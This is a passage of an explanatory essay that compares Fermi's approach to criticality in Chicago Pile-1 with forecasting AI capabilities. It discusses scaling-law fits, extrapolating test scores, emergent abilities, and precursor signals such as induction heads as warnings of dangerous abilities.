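Fermi's curve reaches zero at about the 56th layer. The first prediction from R²/A is 19 layers too low, and the second is 12 layers too high. A single inaccurate reading could explain both errors. If the activity at layer 19 had been 5% lower, 74 instead of 78, the predictions would have been 44 and 50. The drawn radius could also have been slightly off, since the pile was still a shallow dish at that stage.

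The prediction of 68 layers was the only dangerous one in the table, because someone who trusted it completely would have built past the threshold. A builder who went only half the predicted distance before measuring again would have stopped at layer 45, well short of critical.

From layer 25 onwards, the predictions from R²/A all lie between 47 and 56. Those from 1/A start much too low and improve slowly. With 25 layers in place, the prediction from 1/A was layer 33, which is 23 layers too early, while the one from R²/A was only eight layers too early. Fermi's correction for size was clearly worth making to estimate how much graphite and uranium the team would need.

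The case for the correction is less clear if safety is the only concern. Every prediction from 1/A was too low, so a builder who never went past the latest one would never have made the pile critical by accident. The correction removed most of this error and the protection it gave. By layer 54 the correction made little difference, because the activity was nearly tripling in three layers while R² was changing by only a few per cent.

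The later predictions from R²/A were also slightly low, because the last layers added less than the earlier ones. The effective radius grew by 7.5 cm per layer between layers 15 and 19, but by only 4 cm per layer between layers 51 and 54, where the pile was narrowing towards the top. The best uranium and graphite were already near the centre, so the curve flattened towards the end.

Fermi's prediction was good enough for the team to abandon the planned sphere and make the top layers smaller, but his table does not support the U.S. Department of Energy's statement that he could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before the pile was finished. A straight line through the last two readings available at layer 51 misses the critical point by more than a layer, and an average layer held about 700 bricks. Fermi may have done better by drawing a smooth curve through all the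 points.

### Why a 10% error did no harm

Pile-1 had about ten times the volume of a test pile. The test piles were far below critical, and a column of their width would have remained subcritical at any height. The prediction still came within 4% of the right radius because the same equation describes neutrons in a small column and a large ball, with only the shape and size changed.

The equation would not have helped if the reactor's materials had been worse than the samples, so the builders checked large samples of the uranium and graphite they were going to use. They measured how strongly each brand of graphite absorbed neutrons and, for the main brand, tested nine separate lots. They put the best lots in the core and the worst in the outer shell.

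The tests could only cover effects present at low power. Pile-1 ran at half a watt in its first trial, far too little to reveal the build-up of neutron-absorbing xenon that later stopped the first large reactor at Hanford.

The counts taken during construction made the remaining error in the predicted size much less important. At layer 54, the team was extrapolating across two layers rather than a tenfold increase in volume, and the measurements came from the reactor itself, so they already reflected its actual materials and shape.

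The builders also made sure the pile could pass the critical size without starting a reaction. Well before the 56th layer, they put strips of cadmium into slots in the pile. Any one strip was enough to keep even the finished pile subcritical. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to see how close the pile was to critical, and then put them back. If the prediction had been wrong by a layer or two, they would therefore have seen an unexpectedly high reading during one of these checks.

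On 1 December the night crew placed the 57th layer. Measurements showed that the pile would sustain a reaction without its cadmium rods, so the crew locked them in place and waited for Fermi.

The next day's start-up was another approach to critical, this time made by withdrawing a control rod instead of adding layers of bricks. The physicist George Weil pulled the last rod out a foot or less at a time. After each move, Fermi calculated where the neutron count would level off, and everyone waited to see whether he was right. One man stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding back an emergency rod, and three others stood above the pile, ready to pour a cadmium solution over it.

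In mid-afternoon, Fermi told Weil to pull the rod out another foot and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did. With all the cadmium out, k was only about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. After 28 minutes a safety rod went back in and stopped the reaction.

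## Predicting a large model's test scores from smaller models

Fermi could extrapolate from small test piles to a reactor because one equation described both, but AI developers have no such equation. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and assume that the large model will lie on the same curve. This method has predicted loss, the average error in predicting text, well. Its record is much more mixed for scores on tests of particular skills, which matter more for judging danger.

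### Fitting a curve to the loss

A developer planning a large model first trains a series of smaller ones over a wide range of compute. These all use the same kind of network, the same mixture of training text, and the same fixed rules for choosing the other settings at each level of compute. Otherwise, a difference in loss could come from something other than scale.

The developer then fits a scaling law to the results:

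L = E + aC^(−b).

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The other term, aC^(−b), is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. If C is measured in multiples of the smallest model's compute, a is the size of this part for the smallest model. The exponent b determines how fast this part shrinks. With b = 0.15, it halves for every hundredfold increase in compute.

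Suppose models trained with 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² operations have losses of 3.70, 2.70 and 2.20. The first hundredfold increase in operations reduced the loss by 1.00 and the second by 0.50, so the next should reduce it by 0.25, to 1.95 at 10²⁴. Further reductions from 2.20, 0.25 + 0.125 + …, add up to 0.50, so the loss approaches E = 2.20 − 0.50 = 1.70.

Some people leave E out to simplify the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* warns that the simpler curve predicts too low a loss at very large compute. In the example, a curve without E through the last two points predicts a loss of 1.79 at 10²⁴ instead of 1.95. For someone worried about a dangerous ability, this error is on the safe side because it makes the large model look more capable than it will be.

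Small models can accurately predict the loss of much larger ones. Marin, a team that releases its models openly, registered a forecast in advance for the largest model in its Delphi ladder, which took 10²³ operations to train. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast required 300 times less compute than the model and came within 0.2% of the final loss. The same kind of curve also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted one to particle-physics models, then trained five more with up to a hundred times the compute of the largest in the fit, and all five came within 0.7% of the predicted loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with only a few million weights if researchers tune them rigorously, but advises care in extrapolating from them.

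To locate a threshold, a developer has to use the curve in reverse, to estimate the compute needed to reach a certain loss. Because the curve is nearly flat, a small error in loss becomes a much larger error in compute. If the third loss in the example had been measured as 2.22 instead of 2.20, the predicted loss at 10²⁴ would be 1.99, only 2% too high. But the estimated compute needed to reach a loss of 1.95 would rise from 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁴. An error of less than 1% in one measurement would thus make the compute estimate more than three times too high, which is unsafe because a model would reach the threshold with less compute than predicted.

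The effect can be far larger in real ladders. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows this for four published ladders, using a popular version of the scaling law called the Chinchilla law. This version has separate terms for the number of weights and the amount of training text, so there are five numbers to fit instead of three. The usual procedure searches from many starting points and keeps the best curve it finds. For each ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the ladder's largest compute. Depending on the ladder, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for the same loss.

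A better search would remove some of this ambiguity, since the usual procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Some would remain, because on artificial data Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit but differed 75-fold in compute.

The success of Delphi's forecast therefore depended a good deal on how the team did the fitting. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several predictions for the seven largest Delphi runs. The team's own forecast missed the loss by 0.018 on average, while a Chinchilla law fitted to the small runs missed by 0.149. In the worked example, an error of 0.149 would throw off the estimate of the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.95 by more than a factor of 20.

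### Converting loss into a test score

To predict a test score, developers usually fit a second curve that relates the score to the loss. A common choice is the S-shaped logistic curve,

score = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where L₀ is the loss at which the model scores 50% and k sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. On a multiple-choice test the curve starts at the score that guessing would give, instead of at zero.

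An error of ΔL in the predicted loss changes a predicted score of p by about k × p(1 − p) × ΔL. An error of the same size in L₀ has an equally large effect. If k is 10, the score rises from 12% to 88% as the loss falls by 0.4. The error of 0.04 in the earlier example would then shift a score near 50% by about ten percentage points, but a score near 1% by only 0.4 points. A two-stage forecast can therefore look accurate for small models that fail nearly every question and still be far off for the large one.

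The second curve is also hard to fit when the small models all score close to zero, because those scores give almost no information about k or L₀. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Hinted Scaling Laws* when they tried the two-stage method on Delphi and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. They measured each model's loss on the text of the worked solutions and fitted both curves to the smaller models. The forecast was practically a flat line at zero and missed the largest models' scores by 16 to 24 points.

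Marin avoids this problem by fitting the second curve to other developers' models, some of which are strong enough to do well on the test. When van Adrichem and colleagues did the same with eleven outside models, the second curve fitted well. But their forecasts were still poor when they left enough of the larger Delphi models out of the loss curve. The largest model was near the steepest part of the second curve, so small errors in its predicted loss caused large errors in its predicted score.

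Even a perfect forecast of a large model's loss might not be enough to predict its test scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently on a task.

Other forecasts extrapolate test results directly, without using the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes an early example, OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve to smaller models, trained with a thousand times less compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, so a rise from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80% on another. Hard problems therefore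 contribute to the trend long before models solve them regularly. The average followed a smooth curve, but OpenAI noted that results on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even while the average improved.

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, propose a direct formula for the score Q:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

A and α are numbers fitted separately for each test. Halving −ln Q turns the score into its square root, so an increase in compute that halves −ln Q raises a score of 25% to 50%, and another such increase raises it to 71%. In the paper's comparison, two-stage forecasts had about three times the average error of the direct formula. A close fit to the smaller models did not guarantee an accurate forecast. On a test of school science questions, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas but predicted the larger models worse.

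The direct formula helps only once models have begun to succeed. Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because scores that low varied too much to be useful.

### How much depends on the choice of curve

Low scores from small models are consistent with very different forecasts for larger ones. Suppose that models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute score 1%, 2% and 4%. One forecaster assumes that the score will keep doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. Another fits a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, and a third fits one that levels off at 20%.

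| Compute (units) | Score if it keeps doubling | Logistic curve, ceiling 100% | Logistic curve, ceiling 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| 100,000 | 32% | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 64% | 41.4% | 17.0% |

If the dangerous level is 50%, the doubling curve reaches it after about 3.6 tenfold increases in compute beyond the largest model. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% needs about 4.5 tenfold increases, or roughly seven times as much compute as the doubling curve. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 20% never reaches 50%.

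The three existing scores cannot show which curve is right, because every curve fits each of them to within 0.04 points. At a score of 2%, a test would need more than 100,000 questions to reduce chance variation to that size. Training one more model, with 1,000 units, would not help much, because a score of 8% on a 500-question test typically varies by about 1.2 points, as much as the whole gap between the curves. At 10,000 units, the curve with the 20% ceiling would start to differ noticeably from the other two, but those two would still be hard to tell apart.

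The direct formula of Krajewski and colleagues also passes within 0.1 points of the three scores, but by that formula, reaching 50% would take about 8.6 more tenfold increases in compute. They would not apply it to scores this low, but a forecaster who did would estimate 100,000 times as much compute as one who assumed doubling.

A ceiling on scores can come from the test setup rather than the model. If four fifths of the tasks require a web browser and the testers have not provided one, no amount of training compute will take the score above 20%. A forecast that larger models will never score higher would be correct for that test but dangerously wrong for a user who provides a browser.

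A cautious forecaster could use whichever plausible curve reaches the threshold first. Here that is the doubling curve, although an ability that appears suddenly could arrive even sooner.

### How often scores follow a predictable trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They applied a simple mathematical transformation to the loss and checked whether the score on each task then followed a straight line. Only 18 tasks (39%) fitted closely. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped abruptly, were too noisy to fit, or had no trend.

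That percentage depends on what counts as a failure. An abrupt S-shaped rise counts as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate, even if a logistic curve would fit it well afterwards. Some tasks may also have been too difficult for the models in the study. Krajewski and colleagues found that extrapolation became reliable only above a level of compute that varied by task. This makes the low percentage less surprising, but it is little help to someone who has to predict a dangerous ability when all the available models are below that level.

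A trend can also change with details that look unimportant. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared some training text and some test tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in the other. The projects differed in network design, task wording and number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's results seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

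The text used to measure the loss also matters. On one question-answering task, Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on code instead of web pages could reverse which of two training collections appeared better. The training text affects scores even more directly. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on ordinary web pages, scores on general knowledge still rose predictably, but scores on code and mathematics were no better than chance. A developer who borrows a curve from another project assumes it will still hold, much as the supervisor at the Kurchatov Institute assumed a new reflector would have as little effect in his second core as in his first.

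Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they used existing data from two projects, which may share unknown biases, and that better techniques could make these predictions more reliable. Reducing the noise in the tests is an obvious first step.

A model's test score fluctuates even from one stage of its training to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much the score on each of 30 tests varied across the last 30 saved versions of a model with 13 billion weights. They also predicted the model's final scores from a series of much smaller models of increasing size. The predictions were worse for tests with noisier scores, and differences in noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in prediction error across tests.

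Noise can also make a forecast look better than it is. Several tests had prediction errors of 2% or 3% but very different amounts of noise. When a score fluctuates by more than the error, an accurate prediction is partly luck, because a slightly earlier or later version of the model would have given a different error. Heineman and colleagues improved their predictions by averaging scores over several saved versions of the model. They also found that removing the noisiest parts of a test could help, even when fewer than half the questions remained.

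### Hold-out tests and extrapolation distance

Developers usually check a forecasting method with a hold-out test, in which they fit it to the smaller existing models and predict the scores of the largest. The test is most useful when it extrapolates as far as the real forecast. If the existing models took between 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations to train and the planned model will take 10²⁴, the developer can fit the models up to 10²⁰ and predict the one at 10²². This tests the method across a factor of 100, the same as the step to the planned model. Fitting the models up to 10²¹ instead would make the test easier and probably give a smaller error.

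The best method in *Meta Models* used a general-purpose prediction network to correct a Chinchilla law, and it learned only from Delphi runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Its average error in predicting the loss was 0.005 at 3 times that compute, 0.006 at 33 times and 0.032 at 333 times. The fivefold increase between 33 and 333 times may be partly due to chance, because there was only one model at 333 times. But anyone who had tested the method only up to 33 times, where the error had barely grown, would have been much too confident about its accuracy at 333 times.

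The best predictions of test scores extrapolate less far. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The error averaged 2.0 points across twelve tests, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. This is good evidence that some scores are predictable over a modest increase in training compute. It is consistent with the 39% figure because the extrapolation was short, the training recipe was fixed and the models had already started to succeed on the tests.

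Another approach is to watch a single model during training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 earlier training runs. This network used the first 20% of a new run to predict the model's scores over the remaining 80%. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the curves were given the model's true loss at every later stage. Part of the improvement came from using the probability the model gave to each word, and not only the average loss.

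The network's uncertainty estimates were also quite accurate, as the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%. Logistic curves did especially badly on unfamiliar model families, where their errors were around four times as large as on new runs of familiar ones.

Hu and colleagues started each forecast from measurements of the model in question and extrapolated over at most a factor of about five in compute, so they were not predicting large models from small ones in the usual sense. This approach resembles the nightly readings from Chicago Pile-1 more than the test piles that came before it. A developer could use such forecasts to stop a run early, but not to decide whether to start one.

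In a hold-out test, researchers already know the large model's result, so they can try several formulas and report the one that works. Marin's forecast for Delphi is stronger evidence than an equally accurate hold-out test because the team committed to the forecast before it knew the result.

### Giving small models part of the solution

If small models fail every question, a forecaster can make the test easier until they answer some correctly. Van Adrichem and colleagues do this with hints, in one version by showing the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. On GSM8K without hints, the Delphi models scored close to zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

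The method depends on how much extra compute can replace a given amount of help. Suppose a small model scores 30% when it can see 60% of the solution, and each tenfold increase in compute lets a model reach the same score while seeing 20 percentage points less of the solution. After three such increases, a model should score 30% with no help. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit one S-shaped curve to all the scores, with compute and the amount of help as inputs, and then set the help to zero.

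A hint is useful only if a better model can make better use of it. As a check, they tried replacing the model's answer with the correct one in a certain fraction of cases. Every model that scores zero without help then gets the same score at each level of help, so the results don't show how performance changes with compute.

Their most accurate forecasts for Delphi used a different kind of hint. A stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each word, and the experimenters varied how strongly it did so. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a score 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. If the test measured a dangerous skill,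 such a forecast would underestimate the danger.

Ordinary curves can also overestimate a large model's score. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a curve based on the two smallest models predicted that a much larger one would score nearly 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. A forecast based on hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and tests in the study, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

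These results are impressive for a distance of 1,000, but they come from hold-out tests, and Delphi was the only family designed by its developers as a ladder with a single recipe. The forecasts also required repeated training runs. Delphi's average error was 3.3 points with three runs at most levels of compute, but 10.2 points with one run at each level.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works for dangerous skills. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try it on safety tests. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem, so a test of planning a biological attack, for example, would require testers to write out the instructions they want to keep from spreading.

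### Predicting from other developers' models

Forecasters who cannot afford to train a ladder of smaller models can use the published scores of existing models. Developers train their models differently, so the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities. Observational scaling laws therefore replace compute with a measure of ability calculated from the test scores. Kearns (2025) explains this method in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

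The forecaster starts with a table of many models' scores on many tests. Principal component analysis, a statistical procedure, finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models, then a second combination that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. A model's values on the first few combinations summarise its abilities. The forecaster fits a curve that relates these values to scores on a new task. To predict a future model's score on that task, the forecaster must first estimate that model's values.

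Observational scaling laws take little compute and can draw on many models. Kearns objects that the main number they produce largely reflects model size, since larger models tend to do better on everything. He also argues that the method ignores measurement error and fits too closely to the tests it starts from. For example, if a model has seen a test's questions during training, its inflated score raises the estimate of its ability. Kearns proposes a statistical model that allows for measurement error, in which size influences a set of underlying abilities and these abilities influence the scores. It predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

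Neither version solves the problem that van Adrichem and colleagues raise about using outside models in a two-stage forecast. The method works best when some of those models already outperform the one being predicted, because they show where the score starts to rise and how steeply. A small developer can often find such models, but the developer of the world's most capable model can't, and neither can anyone trying to predict a dangerous ability that no existing model has.

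## Abilities that appear suddenly and the signals that precede them

Forecasts of test scores work best when small models have already begun to succeed. For some abilities, every small model does no better than guessing and then a larger one does well, so a forecaster has only a flat line to extend. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps happen inside the models or come from how people score them. A forecaster can use a score that rises more smoothly if scoring causes the jump, but needs a precursor, a measurable sign that appears before the ability, if the model itself changes abruptly.

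### Abilities missing from small models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that appear suddenly. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers among its examples of abilities that appear suddenly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same sharp rise at 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

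Test scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause and proposed a different one. Google later trained a model called PaLM with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3, and it scored above chance on the test.

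The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a mid-sized PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more weights and more training compute did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. A threshold measured on one family can therefore be too high for the next, and a dangerous ability could then appear at a smaller scale than predicted.

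### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only when every step is right, the expected score is

score = p^L.

The average number of wrong steps is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The two measures look very different for a task with ten steps.

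| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | All ten steps right | Average attempts per full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | 9.3 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy per step happens while the score is still low. If a question takes ten steps and every step must be right, raising accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.80 removes an average of three wrong steps but adds only 11 points to the score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes an average of one and a half wrong steps and adds 49 points. On a test with 100 such questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so the testers would probably conclude that it lacked the ability.

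This arithmetic also explains why the direct formula of Krajewski and colleagues can work. Taking logarithms gives −ln(score) = L × (−ln p). If −ln p shrinks as a power of training compute, then −ln(score) does too and is L times larger. The main difficulty is measuring a score that is almost zero.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, because the model earns the mark only if it assigns the highest probability to the right option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with scale but the test shows only whether that score has passed a cut-off. If the hidden scores for many questions pass their cut-offs at about the same scale, the total test score jumps.

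Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong symbols in the models' answers instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got answers completely right more often than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This is weak evidence by itself, because both rules are very common. The paper's results with LaMDA are more convincing. It rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The jumps disappeared, although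 the models and questions were the same.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that steps are not really independent, which can make the formula's predictions too high or too low. Suppose a model gets half of all steps right because it solves a fifth of the problems perfectly and gets 37.5% of the steps right on the rest. The formula predicts a score of 0.1%, but the model will score 20%.

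Now suppose a model always gets nine of the steps right and always fails the tenth. Its average accuracy is 0.9, so the formula predicts a score of 35%, but the model scores 0%. If a slightly larger model learns the missing step, the score jumps to 100%. A tester could not foresee this jump from the average accuracy per step, but one who tracked each step separately would know that only one was missing.

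A smooth measure helps only if testers have thought of it and used it. They have to know the steps of a task and how to give credit for each, which is much harder for a long laboratory procedure than for addition. Even a good smooth measure may not predict the scale at which a jump will occur. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the right answers was improving in small models while the models' scores stayed flat, but they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise.

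*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. If a weapon works only when all ten steps are right, raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.80 to 0.95 makes success more than five times as likely. A smooth curve makes this danger easier to forecast but does not reduce it.

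A user who can check each step and repeat the failed ones does not need to get ten right in a row. With an accuracy of 0.50 per step, this user would need about 20 single-step attempts, compared with about 1,000 attempts at the whole task. An all-or-nothing test therefore makes the threshold seem much further away than it is for this user.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test with two smooth measures, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score. All of them began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. The improvement after that point may be gradual rather than abrupt, but in either case a forecaster who tests only models above that loss has no upward trend to extrapolate.

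*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer counterexample. A transformer, the kind of network used in almost all language models, cannot solve a certain retrieval task unless it has a minimum number of layers, and this limit holds under any scoring rule.

The survey by Schaeffer and colleagues may also have missed some jumps. They searched BIG-Bench by dividing the total rise in a score by a typical rise between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would give only 8.5, which is too low to count, although the last rise is plainly a jump.

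The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities seem to come from the analysis, but they say explicitly that they do not claim language models cannot have such abilities. For safety, it is sensible to look for a smooth measure first, without assuming that one exists.

### Learning that the loss does not show

Loss is a smooth measure, so a sudden fall in loss is hard to attribute to scoring. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten problems with known solutions, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of compute and then dropped rapidly.

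Naidu and colleagues looked inside the models during the flat period. Adding two numbers column by column, for example, requires keeping track of the carries. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the carry from the model's internal activity, and compared it with a probe on an untrained network. Well before the loss fell, the models had begun to represent carries. The researchers call these hidden advances "quiet features".

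A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the study also removed the carry signal from trained models. In 16-bit addition, this raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random signal of the same kind made almost no difference. Most of the other features tested also mattered, but removing the signal for one of the input digits had no effect in 16-bit addition and a very large effect in 32-bit addition.

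They suggest that the loss stays flat because a model needs several of these pieces before it can produce correct answers. This is similar to the ten-step arithmetic example, but the steps are inside the network. The explanation fits their finding that one task had no flat period in its shortest version but developed one as the problems got longer.

The experiment shows that a model can make progress towards an ability with little or no change in its loss. It does not show how common this is in large language models, whose loss averages over a huge number of skills. Naidu and colleagues also knew the algorithms in advance, so they knew what to look for. Many of the quiet features faded after the loss had dropped, perhaps because the models had come to represent the same information in another way. A probe designed to find a precursor could therefore miss it if used too late.

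### Forecasting from a precursor

To turn a precursor into a forecast, a developer first has to identify a mechanism that the ability needs and choose the level of that mechanism that will trigger an alarm. The developer then measures how long after that point the ability usually appeared in earlier training runs. When a new run triggers the alarm, these measurements give a range of dates for the ability, which the developer can record before knowing the outcome.

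*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) identifies a precursor of induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr", a model with this ability will predict "Okafor" again. Transformers do this with two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The first, the previous-token head, records at each position the word that came just before. The second, in a later layer, uses these records to find where the current word appeared before and copies the word that followed it. The previous-token head has to form first, so it can serve as a precursor.

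Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only their random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm went off when the strength of the previous-token head reached 0.10, on a scale where untrained models score close to zero.

The rank correlation between the alarm times and the arrival times was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the alarms came in exactly the order in which the runs acquired the ability. The alarm preceded the ability by a median of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point.

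A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but gave almost no warning, so a high correlation is not enough to show that a signal is useful. Howe chose the best possible loss level with hindsight, but the median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the alarm came after the ability appeared. The loss was falling because induction was already forming.

The same confusion can arise after training. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests probes meant to warn that a model is about to get stuck repeating itself. On one model, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but the median alarm came after the repetition had begun. On two other models, the median alarm came 137 to 232 tokens (words or parts of words) before the repetition began.

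Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. An alarm at step 5,500, for example, would predict induction between steps 6,325 and 6,625. Induction fell within the forecast range in all 15 remaining runs. Even without an alarm, a developer who knew the earlier results could guess step 6,525 every time and never be wrong by more than 875 steps, because the runs were so similar. The alarm narrowed that margin considerably.

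### False alarms in runs where the ability cannot form

Howe measured false alarms using 15 runs designed so that induction would never appear, since an alarm that always goes off would never miss a dangerous ability but would be useless. Ten runs used text without the repetition that makes induction worth learning. The other five used a network with only one layer, which cannot contain the two-part mechanism. None of the 15 runs raised an alarm.

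This test was easy. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the runs without repetition, but it did not, because it would not have helped predict the next word in that simple language. So Howe designed another language, where the previous word helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats. In all 10 runs where induction could not develop, the previous-token head still formed and set off a false alarm.

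Howe combined the precursor with an early, slight improvement in the model's copying. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two of the ten runs where induction did develop. When Howe required both signals at the same check, the false alarms disappeared in both languages. In the ten runs of the harder language where induction developed, the combined signal gave a median lead of 1,900 steps and ranked the arrival times perfectly.

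Howe calls the absence of false alarms certified, which is too strong. Even zero false alarms in 33 blocked runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and the results on the harder language show how much depends on which runs the tester thinks to build. Still, without these runs nobody would have discovered that the original alarm could fail every time.

A signal with few false alarms can also stop working when training changes. In an earlier part of the study, on image classifiers, Howe's best combination of signals gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms. It stopped giving warning when Howe altered the training method, because the change disrupted the signals that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler signal still worked after the change but was more prone to false alarms.

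### Blind tests and a rule that had to change

Howe recorded the rule publicly before running new tests. In the first test, which used wider networks and less repetitive text, all ten runs acquired induction within the predicted range. In the second, which used a different artificial language, nine of ten did, as expected for a 90% range.

Howe then tried to find what determined the delay between the alarm and the ability. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed delay of about 975 steps had held in the blind tests only because the changes made in those tests happened not to affect the speed of learning. Anything that sped up learning could make the ability appear before the forecast range began.

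The ratio of the alarm time to the time the ability appeared was more stable than the delay between them. Over 80 runs, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. In a blind test at a new learning rate, the ability appeared within that range in all five runs.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the new range is much wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, almost 1,400 steps, compared with 300 under the old rule. The arrival times of all 30 original runs spanned only 1,750 steps. The five new runs fell close together, between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm time, so a narrower range may be possible. Nobody yet knows why the ratio is about 84%, or whether it holds for other abilities.

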